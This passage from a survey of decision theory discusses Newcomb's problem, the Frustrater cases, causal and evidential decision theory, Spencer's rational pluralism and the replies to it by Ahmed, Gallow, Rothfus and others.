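Spencer and Wells's explanation starts from the difference between what you objectively ought to do and what it is rational to do. Suppose you can take one of three boxes. The middle box holds $9. One of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other is empty, but you don't know which. You objectively ought to take the box with $10, since it has the highest *actual value*, meaning the value of the outcome you would get by taking it. But you can't use actual value to guide your choice, because you don't know which box holds the $10. It is rational to take the middle box, since an outer box is worth only $5 on average.

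Many philosophers think that a quantity can guide choice if and only if your beliefs and desires fix its value. The firefighter's beliefs fix the expected causal value of each door, but these values are of no use once the card is gone. On the other hand, you can be guided by the actual amounts of money in transparent boxes, which don't depend on your psychology at all. So Spencer and Wells suggest a different test, which they call stable access. You have stable access to a quantity if there is an option such that:

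- you are in a position to know that this option maximizes the quantity; and
- you would still be in a position to know this on the supposition that you choose the option.

In the Semi-Frustrater, you can know which option has the highest expected causal value, but you lose this knowledge if you suppose that you will choose it. For example, if you are sure that you will press the white button with your right hand, you should think the money is in the black box. So you can't set out to maximize expected causal value while being confident both of what you will do and that you will succeed. In Newcomb's problem you can, because taking both boxes still has the higher expected causal value when you suppose that you will take both.

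Spencer and Wells conclude that CDT is right whenever you have stable access to expected causal value, and that expected causal value is irrelevant when you don't. The counterexamples to causal dominance arise where you have stable access to neither expected causal value nor actual value. A weaker principle, that you should choose an option if it causally dominates *all* the others, has no counterexamples involving ideal agents. Two-boxing dominates all the other options in Newcomb's problem, but no option does so in the Semi-Frustrater.

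The view resembles ratificationism, a family of theories on which you should favor options you would still endorse on the supposition that you choose them. A stricter kind of ratificationism ranks every such option above every other, which has strange results. Brian Skyrms described three shells whose contents depend on a prediction. If the predictor expected you to choose J, J holds $1 and the others are empty. If it expected K, K holds $9 and L $10. If it expected L, L holds $9 and K $10. J is the only shell you would still endorse on the supposition that you choose it, so on the strict view you should take J even if you are nearly certain that it's empty. Spencer and Wells's rule applies only if you are already confident that you will take J.

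The drawback is that the rule doesn't cover what to do without stable access. Spencer didn't publish a systematic answer to that question until his later work on rational pluralism.

### The objective argument

Spencer and Wells apply the same idea to actual value, and this gives them their new argument for two-boxing:

1. If you are stably in a position to know that one option has the highest actual value, rationality requires you to choose that option.
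2. In Newcomb's problem, you are stably in a position to know this about taking both boxes.
3. So rationality requires you to take both boxes.

The second premise is hard to dispute. You don't know whether the two boxes together hold $1,000 or $1,001,000, but you know that taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking one. If you suppose that you will take both, you expect the total to be low, but the $1,000 difference stays the same.

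The first premise needs the word "stably". Suppose there are four boxes in a row. The two in the middle are transparent and hold $9 each. The two on the outside are opaque, and one holds $10 while the other is empty. The $10 is in the outside-right box if the predictor expected you to take either box on the left, and in the outside-left box if it expected you to take either box on the right. You believe that you will take the middle-left box, so if the predictor is good enough, you know that the $10 is in the outside-right box. But if you suppose that you will take the outside-right box, you have to conclude that it's probably empty. Spencer and Wells think you should take one of the $9 boxes, even though you know that a different box is better.

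To defend the premise, they argue that on the rare occasions when the objective "ought" can guide you, rational choice can't conflict with it. A one-boxer therefore has to deny that you objectively ought to take both boxes, and the most promising way to do so is Ahmed's. Actual value is, roughly, how good an option looks to someone who knows everything your choice can't *affect*. Ahmed suggested replacing it with "e-actual value", which is how good the option looks to someone who knows everything your choice isn't *evidence* about. In Newcomb's problem, your choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box, so this person doesn't know its contents and prefers one-boxing.

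Spencer and Wells reply that e-actual value gives the wrong results elsewhere. Suppose that in the Frustrater all $100 is in box A. Surely you objectively ought to take A, but the envelope has the highest e-actual value. Or suppose, in the case of the three boxes with $9 in the middle, that you think you are very slightly intuitive about where the $10 is. Your choice then becomes evidence about the outer boxes, and e-actual value switches from favoring the $10 to favoring the $9. It is very odd for a small change in your opinion of yourself to change what you objectively ought to do.

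In a 2014 book, Ahmed had also argued that the best case for two-boxing rests on a principle much like causal dominance. He argued that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices should also accept it for sequences of choices, where he has a counterexample. Spencer and Wells can agree that the principle is false, since the Semi-Frustrater is also a counterexample to it. Their own premise is weaker, and neither counterexample refutes it.

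In *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, a blog post inspired by Spencer and Wells, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the argument a moral form. He supposes that the payoffs are amounts of moral value and that the chooser cares about exactly what matters morally. The chooser knows that taking both boxes is objectively right, yet doing so is irrational according to EDT. Schwarz admits that this isn't a contradiction but finds it unappealing, and points out that it counts against every theory that recommends one-boxing.

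The argument also gives causalists an answer to Huw Price and Yang Liu, who contend in Ahmed's collection that if causation is fully objective, it is mysterious why it should settle what is rational. Spencer suggests that the link is indirect. Rationality is about maximizing your expectation of actual value, and causation matters because an option's actual value is the value of what *would* result from it. Spencer and Wells had called their rule about actual value "virtually undeniable", but in the review Spencer writes that whether a causal account of actual value is defensible "remains to be seen".

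### Objective value and EDT

In *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, Ahmed and Spencer (2019) argue that EDT conflicts with any account of objective value, causal or not. Their permissibility principle is that if options have objective values, it should always be rationally permissible to choose an option you are certain has the highest value. They argue that EDT sometimes forbids this.

To "Newcombize" an account of objective value is, roughly, to build a version of Newcomb's problem out of the values it assigns. Here is a simple way to do it. Let X and Y be your only options, and suppose you are certain that one of two hypotheses is true:

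- High: X has an objective value of 101 and Y has 100.
- Low: X has an objective value of 1 and Y has 0.

X is better by 1 on both hypotheses, so you are certain that it is the best option. Now add a predictor, so that Low is 99% likely given that you choose X and High is 99% likely given that you choose Y. If the news that you have chosen an option is as good as the objective value you would then expect it to have, the figures are:

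- X: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2
- Y: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99

EDT forbids X. The example works on any account of objective value that allows your choice to be evidence about the objective values of your options. E-actual value seems designed to rule out such evidence, but it does so by making an option's value depend on what you take your choice to be evidence for, as the case of the slightly intuitive person showed. It is doubtful that such a value is objective.

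Ahmed and Spencer also discuss two arguments for the conflict that they think fail. One starts directly from Newcomb's problem, and an evidentialist can resist it by denying that two-boxing has the higher objective value. The other starts from "Expectationism", presumably the view that rational choice maximizes expected objective value. In the review, Spencer notes that David Lewis's results show that a similar view about actual value is inconsistent with EDT, but an evidentialist has little reason to accept such a view. The permissibility principle is much weaker, since it applies only when you are certain which option is best.

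EDT's defenders could reject the principle and keep objective values, but it would then be unclear why anyone should care about an option's objective value. The more natural responses are to give up objective value or to give up EDT. Ahmed and Spencer say in their abstract that they disagree about which to give up, but they don't say who takes which side. Spencer and Wells describe Ahmed as "a committed one-boxer" and think it obvious that two-boxing has the higher objective value, so Ahmed is presumably the one inclined to give up objective value. That position isn't absurd, because Ahmed can still say that a particular box holds more money and need only deny that this makes taking it the better choice in some further sense that rationality has to respect.

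### Knowing what you objectively ought to do

In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer (2020) ask how much authority the objective "ought" has. They begin with a well-known case. A hundred miners are trapped in shaft A, and shaft B is empty, but as far as you know the miners are equally likely to be in either. If you block the shaft they are in, all 100 live, and if you block the other, all drown. If you block neither, 10 drown. Blocking a shaft at random saves 50 on average and blocking neither saves 90, so you should block neither. Yet you know that blocking neither is objectively wrong, since blocking one of the shafts would save everyone.

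Most philosophers accept this result. Muñoz and Spencer argue that the same case also refutes a principle these philosophers might still hope to keep, that if you know what you objectively *ought* to do, you should do it. Their argument relies on upward monotonicity, the principle that if you objectively ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, you objectively ought to do the other. For example, if you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France. You know that one of the two shafts is the one you objectively ought to block, and blocking either entails blocking a shaft. So you know that you objectively ought to block a shaft, but you still shouldn't do it.

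Upward monotonicity has some apparent counterexamples. If you ought to mail a letter, it sounds wrong to say that you ought to mail it or burn it. And perhaps Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, but ought not to accept, because he would never write it. Muñoz and Spencer reply that the sentence about the letter may sound wrong because of what it suggests rather than what it means. They also don't need the principle to hold everywhere. An all-knowing adviser would tell you to block shaft A, and so would be advising you to block a shaft.

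In another case, knowing part of what you objectively ought to do is useful. A hundred climbers are in one of two caves, and you don't know which. If you go to the wrong cave first, 50 will die, and 10 more will die on the way down unless you bring snowmobiles. You should clearly bring them, even though you can only guess which cave to try. Muñoz and Spencer think the relevant difference is that snowmobiles save 10 lives whichever cave you try first, while blocking a shaft might save nobody. So the authority seems to belong to objective value, and the objective "ought" has none of its own.

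Even this needs a qualification, which they adapt from Spencer and Wells. Suppose that in the past you have gone to the empty cave first 90% of the time when you brought snowmobiles and 50% of the time when you didn't. You can then expect 0.9 × 50 = 45 deaths with the snowmobiles and 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 35 without them, so you should leave them behind.

This undermines one way of putting the argument for two-boxing, which relied on the objective "ought". Spencer and Wells said that rational choice can't conflict with the objective "ought" when that "ought" can guide you. But you can know that you objectively ought to block a shaft, and you would still know it if you chose to block one, yet you shouldn't block one.

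Their premise, though, is about knowing which *option* has the highest actual value, and their options are mutually exclusive. "Block a shaft" doesn't exclude "block shaft A", so they can't both be options in the same decision. Even if your only options were to block a shaft or to block neither, the actual value of blocking a shaft would depend on which one you would block, and you don't know whether that would save 100 people or none. Muñoz and Spencer also keep a restricted link between the two "oughts". It applies only to options so specific that there are no better or worse ways of carrying them out, and they note that it fits CDT and conflicts with EDT.

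But the restricted link doesn't mention stability. In the case with four boxes, you know that you objectively ought to take the outside-right box, which is as specific as an option can be, yet Spencer and Wells say you should take $9 instead. The two papers are consistent only if the restricted link requires certainty, as Muñoz and Spencer assume in their version of the Miners case. If you are certain of something and think there is at least some chance that you will choose an option, you remain certain of it on the supposition that you choose that option. Ahmed and Spencer's principle is also about certainty, so they don't need a separate condition of stability.

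## Rational pluralism and the case against causal decision theory

Spencer and Wells held that CDT is right whenever its ranking still holds on the supposition that you will act on it, but they had no rule for the cases where it doesn't. Spencer (2019) gives one in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, which appeared online in 2020. The rule still requires two-boxing.

### Why no single quantity works

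Rational monism is the view that maximizing a single quantity always makes options rational. The quantity is V in evidential decision theory (EDT) and U in causal decision theory (CDT), so both theories are monist. Rational pluralism is the view that the quantity varies from one occasion to another.

Newcomb's problem counts against V and the Frustrater counts against U, but some third quantity might handle both. Spencer rules out many candidates with a short proof. Most familiar quantities are *independent*, meaning that how two things compare doesn't depend on what else is available. If you are the tallest person in a room, you are still the tallest after someone else leaves. Suppose that rational choice always maximizes some independent quantity. In the Semi-Frustrater, using your right hand earns an extra $5 but makes you much easier to predict.

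1. Pressing the white button with your left hand is rational there, and pressing it with your right hand isn't. So the left-handed press has more of the quantity.
2. Now remove the black button. Because the quantity is independent, the left-handed press still has more of it.
3. But with only the white button left, your right hand gets you $5 more whatever the box holds, and there are no other options. This is just Newcomb's problem again, and a two-boxer has to use the right hand.

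The proof needs both intuitions. An evidentialist will reject the third step, and a defender of CDT will reject the first.

A monist who accepts both can turn to quantities that do depend on the alternatives. Spencer thinks the existing candidates, including those of Ralph Wedgwood and J. Dmitri Gallow, fail in a version of Skyrms's case of the three shells, since they always favor the same shell, even when you are nearly certain that it's empty. He admits that some quantity must give the right answers, because you could assign 1 to every rational option and 0 to the rest, but nobody would think that an option is rational *because* it scores 1. His main complaint about complicated quantities is that it is hard to see why maximizing them should matter.

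### From U to V in steps

The states in CDT's formula settle everything outside your control up to the moment of choice. Spencer imagines deleting history from these states one slice at a time, starting with the most recent, until only the laws of nature are left, and then deleting the laws as well. Each step leaves a coarser set of hypotheses, with its own quantity:

Uʲ(A) = Σ P(Kʲ) × V(A and Kʲ)

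Kʲ ranges over hypotheses about the laws and the history of the world up to j units of time before the choice. V(A and Kʲ) is how good the news would be that you choose A and that Kʲ is true. The formula gives U when nothing is deleted and V when everything is deleted. The quantities in between are calculated by holding the more distant past fixed and treating your choice as evidence about the rest.

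An option *stably* maximizes a quantity if it maximizes it both on your present beliefs and on the supposition that you choose that option. Spencer's rule is to find the finest quantity that some option stably maximizes. The rational options are the ones that stably maximize that quantity.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes stably maximizes U, so the search stops at once. In the Frustrater, no option stably maximizes U. Suppose you know that the predictor made its prediction at noon yesterday. Any hypothesis that includes the history after noon settles what is in the boxes, so their values still add up to $100, and whichever box you are inclined to take, the other looks better. Hypotheses that cover only the history before noon leave the contents open and specify only how reliable the predictor is. If it is 90% reliable, each box is worth about $10 on these hypotheses. The envelope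 is worth $40 and still looks best if you suppose that you will take it, so you should take it.

A simpler rule, using V whenever U fails, gives the same answers in both cases. Spencer rejects it because of a more complicated case, the Meta-Frustrater. You again choose between two boxes, one holding $100, and get an extra $5 for using your right hand. This time there are two possible opponents, one 90% reliable and the other 50% reliable, whichever hand you use. Before your opponent made its prediction, a very reliable predictor gave you the 90% reliable opponent if it expected you to use your right hand, and the 50% reliable one if it expected you to use your left.

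V is higher for the left hand, at about $50 compared with $15 for the right. But your right hand is better against either opponent, earning $55 rather than $50 against the weaker and $15 rather than $10 against the stronger. Using your left hand is merely evidence that you have the weaker opponent, much as leaving the $1,000 behind is evidence that the opaque box is full. Spencer's rule stops at a quantity that settles which opponent you have but not where the money is, so it recommends the right hand.

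This verdict depends on the order of the predictions. If the opponents had predicted first, the rule would favor the left hand, even though the payoffs and reliabilities would be the same. Spencer mentions this in a footnote and isn't sure it's a mistake. If it is, he would rather delete facts in a different order than give up the theory.

### Is the rule ad hoc?

Spencer argues that there is a single purpose behind going down a list of quantities until one works, in response to the worry that the rule is just designed to give the right verdicts. When actual value can't guide you, you should use the best quantity that can, which is the one that does most to bring about value when you maximize it. This also covers the firefighter with the lost card, who can't be guided by U and has to use an estimate of it.

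To compare quantities, Spencer scores each by the actual value you would expect to get from maximizing it. Among quantities that depend only on your beliefs and desires, U scores highest, which explains why causal decision theory is right whenever U can guide you.

It is less clear why the quantities on Spencer's list should take over when U fails. His view requires that the finer quantities score higher than the coarser ones, and that no quantity outside the list does better. He supports the first claim with a computer simulation of 15,000 random decision problems, each with four options and 16 states. With U's average score set to 1, the other four quantities averaged 0.978, 0.969, 0.965 and 0.964, with V last. He calls the second claim speculative.

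An evidentialist will also object that the scoring in effect measures success by expected causal value, so U can hardly lose. Spencer replies that he has found no plausible measure on which V beats U without sometimes also beating actual value, which would be absurd. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that no such measure exists. The list therefore seems more open to the charge of being ad hoc than the idea behind it does.

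### The Guaranteed Principle

So far, the case against CDT has relied on intuitions about examples, and many defenders of CDT don't trust them. In *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021), Spencer tries to do better by arguing from a general principle about preferences between decisions. It uses two terms:

- A decision *guarantees* $n if you know, of some particular option in it, that choosing that option would get you $n.
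- A decision *forces* $n if you know that every option in it would get you $n.

According to the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent strictly prefers a decision that guarantees $n to one that forces $m whenever m is less than n. Spencer assumes that the agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. The rationale is that extra options can't make a decision worse for someone who will choose well. People who expect to choose badly may reasonably want fewer options, so the principle applies only to perfectly rational agents.

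Suppose you must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 you get $35. In Room 2 you face the Frustrater, but you can guarantee yourself $40 by taking the envelope. A rational agent therefore prefers Room 2.

Someone who always follows CDT, and knows it, also knows that they would never take the envelope. To them, Room 2 is worth only what they expect to get from the boxes. Suppose they are 40% confident that box A holds the whole $100, 40% confident that box B does, and 20% confident that each box holds $50. Suppose also that if one box holds everything, they have a 20% chance of picking it. Then Room 2 is worth:

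0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26

Agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) prefer the $35 in Room 1, which violates the principle. If the predictor is almost perfect, Room 2 is worth almost nothing to them. Spencer concludes that perfectly rational agents don't follow CDT, and so that CDT is false. In his view, avoiding Room 2 is a sensible precaution for someone who is going to take an empty box, and the agent's mistake is being disposed to take a box at all.

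This differs from the familiar complaint that CDT can lead people into a series of choices that is sure to lose money. Spencer discusses an example of Ahmed's in which a transparent box holds $10, and an opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, or a $50 debt if it expected you to take both. Before looking inside, you also have to bet on whether the predictor was right. Someone who follows CDT may well take both boxes and then bet that the predictor was right, which guarantees a loss of $15. Taking only the opaque box and betting that the predictor was wrong would have guaranteed a gain of $25.

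Spencer sees nothing irrational in this. The earlier and later selves are like two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose sensibly but do badly together. But the two selves have no such conflict in the two-room case. If they think the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, both value entering Room 2 and taking a box at $50, entering and taking the envelope at $40, and choosing Room 1 at $35. So the preference for Room 1 looks strange even to someone who is sympathetic to CDT.

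### Rothfus's reply and other defenses

The strangeness arises because, under CDT, your later choice of a box counts as evidence about where the money is while you are outside Room 2, but not once you are inside and choosing.

Gerard Rothfus proposes a version of CDT that treats present and future acts alike in *A plan-based causal decision theory* (2022). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, this version respects the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's example. However, Rothfus concedes that treating present and future acts alike isn't enough to make CDT satisfy the principle in general.

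Spencer had considered a similar escape, in which you choose a whole plan such as "enter Room 2 and take box A", but he rejected it because someone still outside the rooms can't yet choose a box. Another worry about this escape is that the plans with the highest causal value end with taking a box, so a person who follows one will probably leave with nothing. They satisfy the principle but do worse than if they had violated it.

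A defender of CDT could instead try to justify taking the envelope. Solomon's risk-averse version of CDT, from January 2025, allows this, and someone who knows they would take the envelope should value Room 2 at $40. But if the boxes held $200 between them, each box would be worth $100 on average to someone with no idea where the money was, and only a very cautious person would take the $40 envelope instead. Borchert suggests a different defense in a 2023 PhilArchive paper, arguing that the Frustrater is a less secure counterexample when your evidence is too vague to support exact degrees of belief. There may then be no single box that looks better than the envelope on every reasonable estimate.

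### Knowingly choosing the best

Spencer's pluralism also has rivals among people who reject CDT. David James Barnett, Gallow and Abelard Podgorski have each developed a theory of graded ratifiability, which ranks options by how well each compares with its rivals on the supposition that you choose it. For two options, the comparison is:

R(A, B) = U(A, supposing you choose A) − U(B, supposing you choose A)

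Under graded ratifiability, you should choose A if R(A, B) is greater than R(B, A). In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores 1,000 and taking one scores −1,000. In the Frustrater with a perfect predictor, if you suppose you take a box, it looks $40 worse than the envelope. If you suppose you take the envelope, it looks only $10 worse than a box, so you should take the envelope. This single rule therefore gives the verdicts Spencer wants in both cases.

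Spencer objects to graded ratifiability in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* (2023). Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, illustrates the objection with a case. Amelia must choose between envelopes a and b. If her fairy godfather predicted that she would take a, he put $1 in a and nothing in b. If he predicted b, he put $2 in b and nothing in a. She is certain that he predicted correctly. R(a, b) is then 1 and R(b, a) is 2, so graded ratifiability requires b. But if Amelia has decided on a and knows that she will take it, she can work out that a holds $1 and b is empty. The theory still forbids her to take the only envelope with money in it.

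Spencer thinks it is undeniable that you may choose an option if you know both that you will choose it and that it is the best. On his own theory, Amelia may take a if she is confident enough that she will. If she is 80% confident, a is worth $0.80 and b $0.40, and a looks even better on the supposition that she takes it.

In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* (2021), Spencer defends a similar idea about morality, that whether an act is permissible can depend on whether you do it. Many people think that you do nothing wrong by not creating a person who would be happy, but that you are obligated not to create a person who would be miserable. Spencer explains this with a theory on which only the interests of actual people count. If you don't create a happy person called Joy, nobody exists for whom that was worse, so it was permissible. If you do create her,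 it was better for her, and you were obligated to do it. Not creating Joy is therefore permissible only if you don't create her. Spencer denies that an act can be permissible only if you don't do it, because whatever makes an act permissible must still hold if you do it. That is why it is never permissible to create the miserable person, even though nobody exists to be worse off if you refrain. A drawback of the theory is that if you must create either Joy or someone less happy, you are obligated to create whichever one you do create, while many philosophers think that you should create Joy.

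Gallow accepts that graded ratifiability conflicts with Spencer's principle about choosing the best, but argues that CDT and Spencer's own theory do too. Casey must choose between envelopes c and d. If a perfect predictor expected him to take c, there is $1 in c and nothing in d. If it expected him to take d, there is $1,000 in d and nothing in c. Casey is 99.9% confident, correctly, that he will take c. The expected causal value of c is 0.999 × $1, or $0.999, and that of d is 0.001 × $1,000, or $1. Both CDT and Spencer's theory require him to take d. But if knowledge doesn't require certainty, Casey could know that the money is in c.

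Gallow finds a possible answer in one of Spencer's footnotes: you can't know that one option is better than another if the other has a higher expected value. But suppose you know that Grant is six feet tall, and you are 99.9% sure that Emilia is five feet tall, with a 0.1% chance that a growth ray has made her 2,000 feet tall. Her expected height is about seven feet, but it seems you can still know that Grant is taller. Spencer could insist that knowledge requires certainty. But if Amelia is certain to take a, her beliefs on the supposition that she takes b may be undefined, and graded ratifiability might then give her no advice. So Casey's case seems to cancel much of Spencer's advantage.

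Gallow's second charge is weaker. Imogen chooses between i and j. If the predictor expected i, there is $10 in j and nothing in i. If it expected j, there is $2 in i and $1 in j. Spencer's theory requires j, even if Imogen knows that she will take j and therefore that i holds more. Gallow finds it just as intuitive that she may take i. But if she supposes that she takes i, she has to conclude that i is empty, which undermines the knowledge that was meant to support taking it. Spencer therefore has a principled reason to treat her differently from Amelia.

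### Newcomb's problem and the Frustrater combined

Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated* (2024), present a case that causes trouble for graded ratifiability and for Spencer's pluralism alike. You can take box A, box B or an envelope, or you can pay $20 for the same envelope. The envelope holds at least $40, and the boxes hold at least $200 between them. One predictor divides the $200 in the Frustrater's way. Another adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expected you to pay. With both predictions combined, the payoffs are:

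| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted the free envelope | Predicted paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take box B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope free | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay $20 for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Borchert and Spencer argue that anyone who favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should also consider it rational to take the free envelope here. Paying is always $20 worse than not paying, so it resembles one-boxing. The boxes are also as treacherous as before, since doubling the money in them doesn't make the full one any easier to find.

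But if the predictors are perfect, paying brings $60, the free envelope brings $40 and a box brings nothing, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends a box, because at least one box is always worth $60 more than the free envelope.

Averaging the two theories doesn't help either, though Robert Nozick and William MacAskill have discussed that compromise sympathetically. If EDT gets more than half the weight, the average ranks paying above the free envelope, and otherwise it ranks one of the boxes above the free envelope.

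Gallow's version of graded ratifiability recommends a box, because a box looks $60 better if you suppose that you take the free envelope, while the envelope looks only $40 better if you suppose you take a box. The version of the Frustrater with $200 in the boxes already produces this result, so on Gallow's theory the right choice changes from the envelope to a box when the money doubles. A defender could say that larger sums are worth a larger risk, but a perfect predictor leaves no chance of finding the full box.

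Spencer's pluralism recommends paying. Any hypothesis detailed enough to settle what is in the envelope also settles enough about the boxes to make every option unstable under the corresponding quantity. The rule therefore has to move on to hypotheses that leave the envelope's contents open, and under those hypotheses paying is a sign of an extra $40. The theory thus recommends giving up $20 for good news, which is what two-boxers accuse one-boxers of doing.

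In a variant with the same payoffs, one predictor fills the envelope and the other fills the boxes. Spencer's rule can then hold the envelope's contents fixed while leaving the boxes' contents open, and it recommends the free envelope. It is hard to see why this difference should matter to someone deciding whether to pay.

Borchert and Spencer don't say which intuition to give up, and a two-boxer could still look for a theory that keeps both. *Deference and Decision*, a forthcoming paper listed on Rothfus's PhilPeople page, limits what such a theory could achieve. According to its abstract, no theory that agrees with EDT and CDT whenever those two agree can satisfy two plausible principles at once. One is that you should never judge your options by the value of events that your evidence rules out. The other is that if you know what a better-informed version of yourself would do, you should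 do the same. A similar thought made it seem perverse to ignore the friend behind the glass in Newcomb's problem.
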